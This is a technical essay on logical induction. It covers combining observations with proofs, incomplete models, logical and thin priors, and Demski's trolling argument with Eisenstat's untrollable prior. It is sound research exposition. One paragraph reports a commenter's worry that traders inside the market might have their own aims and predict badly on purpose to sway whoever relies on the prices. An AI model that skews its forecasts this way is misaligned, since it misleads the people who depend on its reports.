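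If a slow program generates the data, only the first half of the proof fails, and the user can repair it by waiting to condition on each bit until an efficient program could have calculated it. The theorem then applies, but the camera becomes useless because the inductor uses only observations that could have been calculated without it.

None of this proves that prices conditional on a random record can be exploited. It means that no theorem rules it out.

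### A camera pointed at a slow program

Suppose a program q prints 0 or 1 for each input n. The reasoner knows q's code, but running it on input n takes so long that D releases the answer only on day 2ⁿ. In another room, a much faster computer runs q and displays the outputs on a screen, and a camera shows the reasoner the nth output on day n + 1. Let bₙ be "the nth bit on the screen is a 1" and cₙ be "q prints 1 on input n". Whether b₅₀ is true is both an empirical question, which the reasoner can settle by waiting for the screen, and a logical one, because q's code determines the answer.

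If D releases both theorems and observations, the camera soon gets far ahead of the calculations:

| Day | Bits seen on the screen | Outputs of q calculated by D |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 9 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 | 20 |

The inductor can learn some patterns from the screen alone. Suppose every seventh output is a 0. A trader that bets on this receives its money the next day, so it can bet every time. If it is trader number 100 on LIA's list and reinvests its winnings, the earlier bound implies that, from day 100 on, LIA prices "the next bit is a 0" at 90 cents or less on fewer than 1,460 of those seventh days.

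The inductor also has to learn that the screen matches the program, which means learning bₙ ↔ cₙ for each n. The fast computer always runs q correctly, so each of these sentences is provable from Γ together with the observations, and a program can generate them efficiently. By provability induction, the price of bₙ ↔ cₙ on day n tends to $1, so the difference between the prices of bₙ and cₙ on day n tends to 0.

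Here a bet takes much longer to settle, because D must compute q's output before anybody can compare it with the screen. As with theorems that have very long proofs, each bet ties up a trader's money for far longer than the last. No theorem bounds how long LIA can take to learn the match.

The delay matters both for inferences from the screen to q and for inferences from q to the screen. On day 21 the screen shows that the 20th output is a 1. A person who knew about the computer in the other room would immediately be nearly certain of c₂₀, which D will not confirm for another million days. The inductor can draw this conclusion only if it already puts a high price on the match. Similarly, if somebody proves on day 500 that q prints 0 whenever its input is prime, the price of b₅₀₃ should fall, since 503 is prime. But the proof is about q, so the inductor again needs the match to apply it to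 the screen.

The user could make the match an axiom. Every bit the camera recorded from the screen would then immediately become a theorem about an output of q. But if one pixel were ever wrong, D would eventually become inconsistent, and the criterion would no longer constrain any price.

Another difficulty is that the theory uses one number, the day n, to measure both how long the reasoner has thought and, in this example, how much it has seen. A real reasoner can think for a week between two frames or watch a thousand frames without stopping to think. Its beliefs should have two indices, n for the days of thought and t for the bits seen. The domination theorems describe beliefs as n goes to infinity with t fixed. In the example, such a reasoner has calculated q's next output before it looks. The theorems about pricing the nth sentence on day n describe what happens when n and t grow together,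 and in that case the reasoner nearly always sees q's next output before it has calculated it.

D could also follow an intermediate schedule, such as one bit every n days, and LIA would adapt because it accepts whatever D supplies. But each schedule is a different deductive process with its own unknown waiting times, and prices that can't be exploited relative to one process can be exploitable relative to a slower copy of it. The theory also doesn't compare the value of another day of thought with that of another frame, which a reasoner would want to know when deciding whether to think or observe.

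### Rules that cover only part of the data

Much empirical knowledge concerns only some features of what we see. A person may know that a traffic light turns red after amber without knowing what the cars will do. In the standard example, every even-numbered bit in a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule.

*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) proves that Solomonoff induction can fail on this example, even though the pattern is simple. On some such streams, the probability that M gives to the correct even bit does not converge to 1. The usual guarantee assumes that some computable hypothesis describes the entire stream, and here none does. The failure also depends on M being a semimeasure, which means that its probabilities for a 0 and a 1 can sum to less than 1. If M is rescaled so that they always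 sum to 1, it learns the pattern.

Traders have an advantage here, because they can bet on the even bits and ignore the rest. If D releases the bits on a known timetable, a trader can buy "bit 2k equals bit 2k − 1" whenever its price is low, so the price must tend to $1 even if coin tosses determine the odd bits. This argument does not carry over to P∞ conditional on a record of observations. To show that P∞ learns the pattern, one would want to compare it with a hypothesis that uses P∞'s probabilities for the odd bits and predicts that each even bit equals the bit before it. But P∞ cannot be approximated from below, so there is no reason to think that this hypothesis can be either, and the domination theorem may not cover it.

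Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, makes the comparison work for another predictor. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about how likely a program is to print a 1, even if the program consults the same device. It may answer at random in borderline cases, which prevents self-contradiction. One can use it to define a predictor ξ that dominates a class of hypotheses, including every hypothesis that a program can compute from ξ's own predictions. The class therefore includes the hypothesis that copies ξ on odd bits.

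The two agree on the odd bits, so only the even ones contribute to the difference in their scores. If K is the length in bits of the program that makes the changes, then on every stream that follows the rule

sum over even bits of log₂(1 / ξ's probability for that bit) ≤ K + constant.

If the right-hand side is 100, ξ gives the correct even bit a probability of one half or less no more than 100 times, whatever the odd bits are. Kusum extends the method to rules that specify only a range, such as "the chance of a 1 is between 0.3 and 0.6", and proves that ξ's predictions approach the permitted range with probability 1.

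Kosoy's *Forecasting using incomplete models* proves a similar result using a market of gamblers. An incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions over streams, where convex means that any mixture of two members is also a member. Given a countable list of such sets, the main theorem constructs a forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability 1, to every set on the list that contains the true distribution. This holds even if the environment's behaviour depends on the forecasts.

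One of Kosoy's examples is a noisy sensor with three possible readings. With probability 0.3, it shows a random reading regardless of the state of the world, so each reading has a probability of at least 0.1. The model is the set of all distributions that meet this condition. If the forecaster gives the third reading a probability of only 0.04, a gambler can pay 4 cents for a bet on it that is worth at least 10 cents on average under every distribution in the set. Because the set is convex, some bet of this kind exists whenever a forecast falls outside it. The forecaster keeps the gamblers' profits bounded, so its forecasts must move towards the set.

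These results fill logical induction's gap in handling observations, but they do not address logical uncertainty. Kosoy's analysis ignores computing time, and a program can approximate a reflective oracle only in the limit, with no way to tell when an answer will stop changing. For both predictors, "the screen shows q's outputs" is an ordinary hypothesis that determines every bit, so neither result covers what to believe before there has been time to run q.

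### Bets that no observation settles

Scientific theories often make claims that no finite set of observations can settle. Suppose the camera watches a lamp that never comes on, and each day D releases "the lamp is off today". The price of tomorrow's sentence tends to $1. But "the lamp is always off" does not follow from any finite number of these observations, so by non-dogmatism its limiting price is below $1.

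In 1964 Haim Gaifman proposed that a reasoner's belief in a general law should approach certainty as the set of examples it has seen grows to include all of them. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method with coherent limiting beliefs can meet this requirement, so the failure is not specific to logical inductors.

A single flash could refute the law about the lamp, but it would not refute "There is a day after which the lamp stays off", and a dark year would not confirm it. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, object that logical induction does not use the structure of such sentences. Plausible worlds follow the rules for "and", "or" and "not", but ignore those for "there is" and "for all". A share in such a sentence may never pay out, so a trader with a foolish opinion about it may never lose money.

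Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that valuing the share by checking the claim on the days observed so far does not solve the problem. Their example is the claim "some number is at least as large as every number", which is false. Among the numbers up to any limit t, however, the claim is true, because t is at least as large as all of them. The share would therefore be worth $1 every day forever. They also prove that no computable rule for valuing shares can converge to the truth on all sentences once the sentences contain enough alternations of "there is" and "for all".

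Their own proposal turns each share into a game. The owner of "there is a day after which the lamp stays off" may exchange it for a claim about particular days, such as "the lamp stays off after day 1,000". An opponent then chooses finitely many later days to check, and the owner receives $1 if the lamp is off on all of them. Every game therefore ends in a claim that observation can settle, but the price now measures how well someone can play. A trader who is sure that the lamp will burn out, but does not know when, would not pay much for the share. The authors accept this and connect it with constructivism, the view in the philosophy of mathematics that proving something exists requires being able to produce it.

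### Universal inductors

The closest thing to a common framework is *Universal Inductors*, a post Scott Garrabrant wrote after the 2016 paper. A universal inductor is a computable sequence of probability distributions P₁, P₂, P₃, … over infinite bit strings. If the nth bit stands for the nth atomic sentence, these distributions also set a price for every combination of sentences. The prices must form a logical inductor over an empty deductive process, which never releases anything. A follow-up post, *What are universal inductors again*, gives a construction similar to LIA.

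The user then adds all knowledge by conditioning. To obtain an inductor over Peano arithmetic, the user assigns the sentences of arithmetic to bits and conditions Pₙ on what D has released by day n. Conditioning the same distributions on the theorems of ZFC gives an inductor over ZFC. A user with a camera could reserve the odd-numbered bits for mathematics and the even-numbered bits for camera data, and condition on theorems and observations in the same way.

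Because each Pₙ is a probability distribution, some of the problems with conditional prices disappear. The probability of "φ and ψ" is never higher than that of ψ, so the ratio needs no cap. Once the camera has shown a bit, that bit's conditional probability is exactly 1, provided the record had a positive probability. The denominators can still be small, however. The record of observations is also still restricted, because Garrabrant's claim about conditioning concerns deductive processes, which a program must be able to generate. He states this claim informally and without proof.

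Garrabrant also leaves open whether the limits of two universal inductors always dominate each other. Any two universal semimeasures do, so if two people use Solomonoff induction with different programming languages, their probabilities for the same data differ by at most a constant factor. If the limits of universal inductors do not always dominate each other, then for any factor there are two inductors and a string of observations to which one gives that many times more probability than the other, even with unlimited time to compute.

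## What a good logical prior would be

A Bayesian reasoner starts from a prior, the probabilities it assigns before it sees any evidence, and its conclusions can depend heavily on that starting point. A *logical prior* would do the same job for reasoning about mathematics, but people use the term for three different things:

- *First-day beliefs* are the prices a reasoner posts before it has had time to think.
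- *Limiting beliefs about independent sentences* are the probabilities it ends with for sentences that no proof will ever settle.
- An *updating prior* is one distribution, fixed at the start, from which all later beliefs follow by conditioning on whatever the reasoner has proved or calculated since.

For an ordinary Bayesian, a single distribution does all three jobs. A logical inductor separates them, because an algorithm like LIA searches for new prices every day instead of conditioning the old ones. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* shows that an inductor also cannot post the same distribution every day, because a trader can exploit constant prices.

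### First-day beliefs

The logical induction criterion allows any prices on any finite number of days, so it does not constrain first-day beliefs, but an algorithm still has to set prices on the first day. LIA assigns a price of 0 to every sentence it has not yet listed. The construction in *What are universal inductors again* instead finds the last bit that appears in any trader's formula on day n, sets prices for the bits up to that point, and treats each later bit as a fair coin toss.

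A default probability of 50% seems more sensible than 0, but its effect depends on which sentences get their own bit. Suppose ten bits stand for the ten possible values of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π. Each value then has a probability of 50%, and the probability that exactly one of the ten sentences is true is 10/1,024, or about 1%. Conditioning on exactly one being true gives each value the correct probability of 10%. Now suppose the bits instead answer the questions "is it a 0?", "if not, is it a 1?", "if not, is it a 2?" and so on. The probability of a 0 is then 50%, and that of a 7 is 1/256.

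Any rule that spreads belief evenly over a list of options has this weakness. *What Logics of Induction are There?* illustrates it with ten numbered tiles. If "tile 1" turns out to stand for four smaller options, there are now thirteen options, and spreading belief evenly over them raises the probability of tile 1 from 1/10 to 4/13.

### Limiting beliefs about independent sentences

The theory says more about limiting beliefs. Non-dogmatism keeps the limiting price of an independent sentence strictly between 0 and 1, and Garrabrant and colleagues sharpen this with a theorem they call the Occam bounds. For every logical inductor there is a constant C > 0 such that every independent sentence φ satisfies

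C·2^(−κ(φ)) ≤ P∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C·2^(−κ(φ)).

As before, the complexity κ(φ) of a sentence φ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ. The programs are written in a language where no program is the beginning of another, so the sum of 2^(−κ(φ)) over all sentences is at most 1.

The proof uses that sum as a budget. For each k, trader k sets aside 2^(−κ(φ)) dollars for every sentence φ, at most $1 in all. When φ costs less than 2^(−κ(φ))/(k + 1), the trader can buy k + 1 shares of it with that money. No program can compute κ, but a program can approximate 2^(−κ(φ)) from below by running all programs and noting which have printed φ so far. If no constant C worked, then for every k some consistent sentence would become cheap enough for trader k to buy k + 1 shares. Each share would be worth $1 in some plausible world, so the trader would gain at least k dollars there. Running these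 traders together at smaller and smaller sizes would then exploit the prices.

If κ(φ) is 20, then 2^(−κ(φ)) is about 10⁻⁶, and the limiting price lies between about C × 10⁻⁶ and 1 − C × 10⁻⁶. The theorem gives no value for C, which differs from one inductor to another.

For LIA, C depends on the list of traders, as the earlier bound on their gains shows. A trader in place j that never risks as much as $1 gains less than 3·2^(j+1) dollars, which is $12 for the trader in first place. If that trader is the Occam trader with k = 12, no sentence can ever become cheap enough for it to buy all its shares, and C is at least 1/(2k + 2) = 1/26. The factor of 2 allows for the gradual orders that continuity requires. If the first Occam trader able to break its limit is in place 100, it needs a k of about 7.6 × 10³⁰, and the same argument gives only C ≥ 6 × 10⁻³². The guaranteed minimum for a sentence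 of complexity 20 is then about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ instead of 4 × 10⁻⁸.

Some sentences have a higher minimum probability than their own complexity suggests. One example is the conjunction of the first n axioms of ZFC. For a typical n that is 1,000 bits long, this sentence has a complexity of about 1,000, so its Occam minimum is about C × 10⁻³⁰¹. Uniform non-dogmatism gives a single positive minimum that holds for all n, provided ZFC is consistent with the base theory.

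Because a sentence and its negation differ in complexity by only a few bits, the Occam bounds rule out probabilities near 0 and near 1 and allow anything in between. Despite their name, they therefore do not favour simple answers over complicated ones.

### Two inductors that disagree for ever

Two inductors over Peano arithmetic can differ as widely as that allows. Let φ be "Peano arithmetic is consistent", and suppose LIA has one extra trader. Each day this trader buys a share of φ if the price is 89 cents or less and sells one if the price is 91 cents or more. Between those prices, its order changes smoothly and passes through zero at 90 cents. It has no budget limit, and the market maker sets prices against the sum of its order and the trading firm's.

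The market maker keeps the combined gain of the firm and the extra trader below $1 in every plausible world. The firm never loses more than $2, so the extra trader gains less than $3. The average value of the extra trader's holdings, with a weight of 0.9 on worlds where φ is true and 0.1 on worlds where φ is false, is therefore also below $3. The trader buys only below 90 cents and sells only above, so this average never falls, and it rises by at least a cent on every day when the price is outside the range from 89 to 91 cents. So there are fewer than 300 such days, and the limiting price lies in that range.

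The resulting prices still form a logical inductor. The average is never negative and the extra trader gains less than $3 where φ is true, so it loses less than $27 where φ is false. The firm's own gain therefore stays below $28. That gain would grow without limit if any efficient trader exploited the prices, so no efficient trader exploits them.

Replacing 90 cents with 10 cents gives a second inductor over the same theory that ends near 10 cents. More computation cannot bring the two prices together, because D never proves or disproves φ, and betting cannot either. A trader that thinks 10 cents is too low can buy ten shares with its dollar, but its possible gain stays at $9 unless the price falls further. The criterion rules out a price that sinks towards 0, because shares then become cheap without limit, but it allows any fixed price above 0.

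Nobody would add such a trader by accident, but the order of the traders in LIA's list has a similar, weaker influence. Moving a trader from position 100 to position 1 multiplies its weight in the trading firm by 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹.

A mathematician would say that the inductor that prices the consistency of Peano arithmetic at 90 cents is the better one, because Peano arithmetic has produced no contradiction in more than a century of use and ZFC proves it consistent. But the logical induction criterion does not rate a reasoner over Peano arithmetic any higher for assigning that price.

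### Why averaging does not help

One might settle such a disagreement by averaging the two sets of prices. Sam Eisenstat asked whether an average of two logical inductors over the same deductive process is always a logical inductor. It is not, as *the set of logical inductors is not convex* proves. (A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members.)

The counterexample uses the inductors P and R from the discussion of traders' time limits. For the sentence χₙ, "P's price for χₙ on day n is below 50 cents", P's price is near 50 cents, while R's is near $1 or near 0, whichever is right. The average of the two is therefore close to

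(½ + 1)/2 = ¾ if χₙ is true, and (½ + 0)/2 = ¼ if χₙ is false.

The average price is always near 75 cents when χₙ is true and near 25 cents when it is false. A trader can therefore earn about 25 cents per share by buying when the price is near 75 cents and selling when it is near 25 cents. It does not have to work out whether χₙ is true, because the price already indicates this. If it waits for D to settle each bet before making the next, it can make unbounded gains with bounded risk.

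The example relies on one inductor's traders having far more computing time than the other's. A commenter asked whether averaging would work for inductors whose traders could see each other's prices, and the discussion leaves this open.

The counterexample concerns daily prices, but the disagreement about Peano arithmetic is between limits. Eisenstat then asked whether the limits form a convex set, and a reply showed by a counting argument that they do not. A program generates each logical inductor's prices, and programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3, …, so there are only countably many inductors and limits. If two inductors end at 90 cents and 10 cents, each real weight between 0 and 1 gives a different average. There are uncountably many such weights, so most of these averages are not the limit of any inductor.

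The remaining case is weights that a program can compute, such as one half. A single sentence is easy to handle, because the extra trader can hold the price of φ near 50 cents as easily as near 90. The open question is whether some inductor matches the average of two limits on every sentence at once.

### The problem of thin priors

In *Open problem*, Benson-Tilsen asks for an updating prior, which he calls a *thin* logical prior. The motivation comes from an agent that has to make plans. In the counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. Once the agent has seen tails, paying just costs it $100. An agent that updates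 on the toss before choosing will refuse, so it has a reason to commit to paying before the toss.

Benson-Tilsen describes this as a change in what the agent cares about. Before the toss, the agent trades losses in the tails world against gains in the heads world. Afterwards, it gives the heads world no weight. One could object that the agent only ever cared about the real world and has now learned which one that is. Benson-Tilsen replies that observations always leave several worlds possible, so the agent still has to trade one against another, and there is no obvious way to split these trade-offs into fixed goals and changing beliefs.

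When the uncertainty is about a coin flip, an agent can avoid this problem by using a fixed prior to choose, once, a policy that specifies what to do after each observation. Such an agent is called *updateless*. It pays when the coin lands tails, and its earlier self has no reason to restrict its later choices.

The coin can be replaced by the parity of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π. Before calculating the digit, the agent has to weigh a world where it is even against a world where it is odd, although one of them is logically impossible. After the calculation, the agent rules out the impossible world, and the conflict returns. To be updateless here, the agent needs a prior that remains uncertain about the digit no matter how long the agent spends computing that prior.

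Universal inductors fail this test. If the user conditions one on enough axioms of Peano arithmetic to define π, its answer about the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit is at best about 50% on day 10. By day 10¹⁰⁰, roughly speaking, its answer is close to 0 or 1, even though the user has conditioned on nothing new, because the traders have calculated the digit and their bets have moved the price. The user can then no longer get a reasonable answer about what the inductor would have believed if the digit had been different.

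Stated formally, a thin prior could be a computable distribution P over infinite strings of bits, where each bit gives the truth value of a sentence. For any finite record o of the results of computations, a program should be able to compute P(o) in a reasonable time for a record of that length. The agent's beliefs are then P conditioned on o. A more general version assigns a separate distribution P[o] to each record, as the best guess about a world in which computations come out as o specifies. This reduces to a single distribution if

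P[o and ψ](φ) = P[o](φ and ψ) / P[o](ψ).

Another version also takes the agent's action as an input. Benson-Tilsen sets four requirements:

- *Updateless.* Computing the prior more precisely must not bring in new logical facts. A prior brings in a fact when it starts to penalise worlds where that fact fails.
- *Informative about policies.* The prior must give good probabilities for what each policy would lead to.
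- *Able to learn from computations.* Conditioning on more results must improve the agent's beliefs.
- *Thin, not small.* A small prior is a finite state of belief, computed once, that determines which computations to run next. An agent built on one would be stable, but an observer could say little about it except that it does whatever looked best at that one moment. Benson-Tilsen would accept a small prior that people understood well.

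The prior may contain some logical facts from the outset. Only newly learned facts set the later agent against the earlier one.

Two extremes show how the requirements conflict. Treating every bit as a fair coin is perfectly updateless. It is also the maximum-entropy distribution, the classical choice for someone with no information. But it cannot learn, because after a program has printed a million 0s, it still gives the next 0 a probability of one half. A universal inductor learns such patterns, but it keeps taking in new facts, so it is not updateless.

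A natural compromise is to stop a universal inductor on day N and use later results only by conditioning on them. The resulting prior gains no facts after day N, but the theorems about inductors no longer apply to it, because they describe what happens as the days go on. Demski's prior draws sentences at random and keeps the consistent ones. According to *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, a computer approximates this prior better by spending longer checking for consistency. But each check that finds an inconsistency penalises worlds for violating a logical fact, which the updateless requirement forbids.

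One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's post thought that the traders' hidden learning mattered more for beliefs than for decisions. Some traders may have their own aims and predict badly to influence whoever relies on the prices. If so, users should not trust the prices at finite times, even if the inductor has run long enough to learn every logical fact the users know. Someone agreed in reply that this version of the problem was probably more useful, but defended the decision problem as a paradox, since we would like to think of what we care about as fixed, yet everyone has to learn logical facts. They added that maximising expected utility may be the wrong ideal.

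How much the instability matters depends on the purpose of the prior. Someone who only wants a good probability for a conjecture loses nothing when a calculation changes that probability from one half to 0 or 1. The instability hurts an agent whose payoff depends on what it would have done in the world that the calculation ruled out.

### Criteria for choosing a prior

Benson-Tilsen suspects that mathematics alone cannot determine the choice of a thin prior, because the choice depends partly on human judgement. An older field, *pure inductive logic*, gives some support to this suspicion. It grew out of the work of W. E. Johnson, John Maynard Keynes and Rudolf Carnap, and it studies what probabilities a rational agent should give to sentences about a world it knows nothing about. Its practitioners propose principles and prove which probability assignments satisfy them.

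No assignment of probabilities to sentences satisfies all the attractive principles. One principle makes sentences about different individuals independent of each other. Another, named after Hans Reichenbach, requires predictions to approach the frequencies observed so far. These two principles conflict because, if the colours of a thousand balls are independent of the colour of the next one, seeing a thousand red balls doesn't change the probability that the next one is red.

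Even principles that are compatible may leave a choice. Suppose every object is red or not and round or not, which makes four kinds. One principle is that swapping the names of objects changes no probability. Another, due to Johnson, is that the probability that the next object is of a given kind depends only on the number of objects seen, n, and the number of that kind among them, k. Together they force the formula

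(k + λ/4) / (n + λ)

for some λ, which measures how slowly the agent learns. If eight of the first ten objects were red and round, λ = 4 gives a probability of 64% that the next one is too, and λ = 40 gives 36%. Neither principle favours one value of λ over the other.

These principles also fit arithmetic badly. The names 7 and 8 are not interchangeable, since 7 is prime and 8 is not. Pure inductive logic also assumes Gaifman's condition, that the probability of "some object has this property" is the limit of the probabilities of "one of the first n objects has it". In arithmetic this would give "Peano arithmetic is consistent" a probability of exactly 1, because for each n, Peano arithmetic proves that none of the first n proofs ends in a contradiction. Non-dogmatism requires a probability below 1, so a prior over Peano arithmetic cannot satisfy both conditions.

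The philosopher John Norton argues in *No Universal Rules for Induction* that searching for general principles of induction is a mistake, because particular facts justify inductive inferences. Facts about chemical elements support generalizing from some samples of an element to all of them, whereas facts about the weather do not support a similar inference. On this view, we should expect two people who disagree enough about the facts to draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and no single prior is right for both.

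Norton's examples are empirical, but confidence in the consistency of Peano arithmetic has a similar basis. That confidence rests on the record of using Peano arithmetic and on proofs in stronger theories, and someone who doubted the stronger theories could reasonably be less confident.

The commenter who worried about the traders' aims agreed that the correct prior may be a matter of judgement, but expected there to be a solution if the prior only has to be "not actively bad". Such a standard might rule out a price of 10 cents for the consistency of Peano arithmetic but allow both 90 and 95 cents. It would have to be stricter than the logical induction criterion, which allows all three prices.

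## Updating on proofs by Bayes' rule

A Bayesian who learns that ψ is true changes their belief in φ from P(φ) to P(φ | ψ). Logical inductors don't update this way. When D releases ψ, LIA's new price for φ need not equal the previous day's price for φ given ψ.

Garrabrant and colleagues ask only for "approximate Bayesianism", meaning conditional probabilities that roughly obey Bayes' theorem and keep the good properties of the unconditional ones. Their theorem on closure under conditioning provides this, but it concerns whole sequences of conditional prices and doesn't relate today's conditional price to tomorrow's actual price.

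A single prior updated on proofs by Bayes' rule would be easier to examine, since the reasoner's beliefs after any list of proofs could be calculated from it. Abram Demski looked for such a prior over arithmetic for another reason, which is also the worry behind thin priors. An agent has a reason to modify itself if its later self would respond to a proof in a way that looks wrong to the agent now.

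### Pushing a belief down and up

In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski proves that such a reasoner is at the mercy of a "troll", someone who reveals only true theorems but chooses which ones and in what order. The simplest version of the argument, which he credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, has four premises:

- A program can compute the probability P(φ) of every sentence φ.
- P obeys the laws of probability as far as "and", "or" and "not" are concerned.
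- P gives no theorem of Peano arithmetic probability 0. Demski calls this weak non-dogmatism. Without it, the reasoner might have to divide by 0 when it saw a proof.
- When someone reveals a theorem, the reasoner conditions P on it.

Suppose P(φ) = 1/2, and let ψ be a theorem that the reasoner doesn't yet recognise as one. It gives ψ a probability of 1/2 whether or not φ is true. The troll now reveals "φ implies ψ", which is a theorem because anything implies a theorem. This rules out the worlds in which φ is true and ψ is false:

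| World | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| φ true, ψ true | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| φ true, ψ false | 1/4 | 0 |
| φ false, ψ true | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| φ false, ψ false | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Belief in φ has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3. If the troll had revealed ψ itself, belief in φ would have stayed at 1/2. The troll lowers it by withholding ψ and revealing a weaker statement that counts against φ. Demski compares this to learning that the axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, in which one cuts a ball into finitely many pieces and reassembles them into two balls of the original size. Many people trust the axiom a little less after hearing this.

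In general, the revelation multiplies the odds of φ by P(ψ | φ):

P(φ and ψ) / P(not-φ) = P(ψ | φ) × P(φ) / P(not-φ).

If the troll keeps finding theorems to which the reasoner gives a probability of 1/2 given φ and everything revealed so far, the odds of φ go from 1:1 to 1:2, 1:4 and 1:8, so its probability falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5 and 1/9. After ten such theorems, the probability of φ is 1/1,025.

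The troll can push the belief back up by using a refutable sentence χ that has probability 1/2 for the reasoner, conditional on φ being false. "χ implies φ" is a theorem, because a refutable sentence implies anything. Revealing this theorem removes half of the probability of not-φ, which doubles the odds of φ. Three such theorems raise the belief from 1/9 back to 1/2, and three more raise it through 2/3 and 4/5 to 8/9.

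The troll can repeat this forever, pushing the belief in φ below 2⁻ⁿ and then above 1 − 2⁻ⁿ in round n, so the belief never settles. The reasoner still sees every theorem eventually, because the troll can insert its extra theorems into any list of theorems a finite number at a time. This requires the probability of φ to stay strictly between 0 and 1, which is guaranteed for any independent φ if the prior gives every consistent sentence positive probability.

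The troll can also manipulate the reasoner's belief in a decidable sentence until it shows the reasoner a proof or disproof of that sentence. For example, if the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 3, the troll can drive the reasoner's probability for that true statement below one in a thousand before showing the reasoner a proof.

### Why the troll never runs out of theorems

Each push needs a theorem ψ whose probability given φ is 1/2 or less. If there were none, every theorem would have a probability above 1/2 given φ, and every refutable sentence would have one below 1/2, because its negation is a theorem. A program that computes P could then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which is impossible, so a suitable ψ exists. The updated probabilities still satisfy the premises, so another suitable theorem exists after every push. The same argument, applied to not-φ, shows that the refutable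 sentences needed for the upward pushes exist.

The troll can find ψ by listing theorems and computing P(ψ | φ) for each, but the proof sets no limit on how long this takes. *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, a sequel by Demski, notes that a troll with less computing power can succeed using theorems that each have a smaller effect. If each has a probability of 0.9 given φ, seven are enough to halve the odds of φ, and 66 are enough to reduce even odds to below 1 to 1,000.

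The argument depends on P being computable. A prior that gave every theorem probability 1 from the start would not change when the troll revealed a theorem, but no program can compute such a prior.

Demski's main theorem covers a reasoner that conditions on "'φ implies ψ' is provable" instead of on the implication itself. This reasoner trusts that whatever is provable is true, so it takes φ to imply that nobody can refute φ. The troll can halve the odds of "nobody can refute φ", and belief in φ then has to fall too.

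Demski is more concerned that mathematical reasoners might troll themselves than that someone else will try to troll them, which may never happen. A theorem prover outputs theorems in some order, and a Bayesian updating on them would need to know which orders are misleading.

### Why a logical inductor's prices settle

A logical inductor's prices converge whatever order the theorems arrive in, because if they swung forever, a trader could keep profiting by buying low and selling high. This holds even if the troll is a program that reads LIA's prices before choosing which theorems D releases next, since D is still computable.

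Suppose the troll keeps moving the price of φ from 1/9 to 8/9 and back. A trader that puts all its money into φ near the bottom and sells near the top multiplies its money at least sevenfold each time, even with the gradual orders that continuity requires. If this trader is number 100 on LIA's list and starts with just under $1, its gains must stay below 3·2¹⁰¹ dollars, so fewer than 40 such swings can happen from day 100 on.

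The trader bets on the pattern in the prices, so it doesn't have to know about the troll or understand φ. The Bayesian in Demski's argument has no comparable way to respond to its own record, so it gives the fortieth misleading theorem as much weight as the first.

This protects only against swings that never end. The troll can still mislead a logical inductor for a long time, and no result guarantees that an independent sentence will have the same final price regardless of the order in which the theorems appear.

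### Eisenstat's prior

In a discussion of the trolling result, someone remarked that the trolled Bayesian ignores where its information comes from. Suppose a person shows you one blue ball after another from a pit. If they draw at random, the pit is probably mostly blue, but if they are deliberately picking blue balls, you learn much less about the pit. Similarly, a reasoner could condition on the fact that someone chose to reveal a theorem.

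Sam Eisenstat found a prior that makes a simple version of this idea work. Demski presented it in *An Untrollable Mathematician* and again, in drawings, in *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*. It imagines a random sequence of sentences:

1. Fix a distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive probability.
2. Draw a sentence from μ. Keep it if it is consistent, by propositional logic alone, with the sentences already kept. Otherwise discard it.
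3. Repeat for ever.

The prior probability of φ is the chance that the procedure ever keeps φ. It eventually keeps exactly one of φ and not-φ. Demski's earlier random construction also kept consistent sentences, but it required full logical consistency, which no program can check. With this procedure, a program can check each sentence with a truth table and compute P(φ) to any desired accuracy.

Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the kept sentences as a forecast of what the reasoner will be shown. When the nth theorem ψ arrives, the reasoner conditions on "the nth sentence is ψ", whereas the trolled Bayesian conditions on "ψ is true", which here would mean that ψ appears somewhere in the sequence.

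A small example shows the difference. Suppose the first sentence revealed is "φ implies ψ", and the only later draws that matter are φ, not-φ, ψ and not-ψ, all equally likely. Conditioning on the truth of the implication gives φ a probability of 1/3, as before. Conditioning on its being the first sentence means continuing the procedure from there:

- If φ comes next, φ is true.
- If not-φ comes next, φ is false.
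- If ψ comes next, the implication no longer restricts φ, which has an even chance.
- If not-ψ comes next, φ has to be false.

The probability of φ is therefore 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 3/8.

The gap widens as the troll continues. However many implications it reveals, the procedure's next draw still comes from μ, and if φ is undecided, it has a chance of at least μ(φ) of being the next sentence kept. The same goes for not-φ. So until the revealed sentences settle φ,

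μ(φ) ≤ belief in φ ≤ 1 − μ(not-φ).

If μ gives φ and not-φ a probability of 1/20 each, the belief in φ stays between 5% and 95%. This protection comes entirely from conditioning on the revelation of theorems. Eisenstat's P still meets the trolling argument's premises about P, so the troll would defeat a reasoner that conditioned P on the truth of theorems.

### Why the beliefs converge

Beliefs with lower and upper bounds could still swing between them forever. A commenter on Demski's post gives a tidy version of the proof that the beliefs converge. Suppose μ(φ) is 1/20, and let Φ be a finite set of sentences that includes φ and has all but 1/2,000 of the total weight of μ. The chance of drawing some sentence outside Φ before drawing φ is then less than 1 in 100, whatever the troll has revealed. Drawing φ settles its truth value, because the procedure either keeps φ or discards it when the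 kept sentences already rule it out.

With a probability of over 99%, then, whether φ comes out true depends only on which assignments of truth values to the sentences in Φ are still possible. There are finitely many of these assignments, and each new theorem can rule some out but never bring any back. Once theorems have ruled out all the assignments they ever will, no further theorem can change belief in φ by more than one percentage point. A larger Φ gives the same result for any smaller margin.

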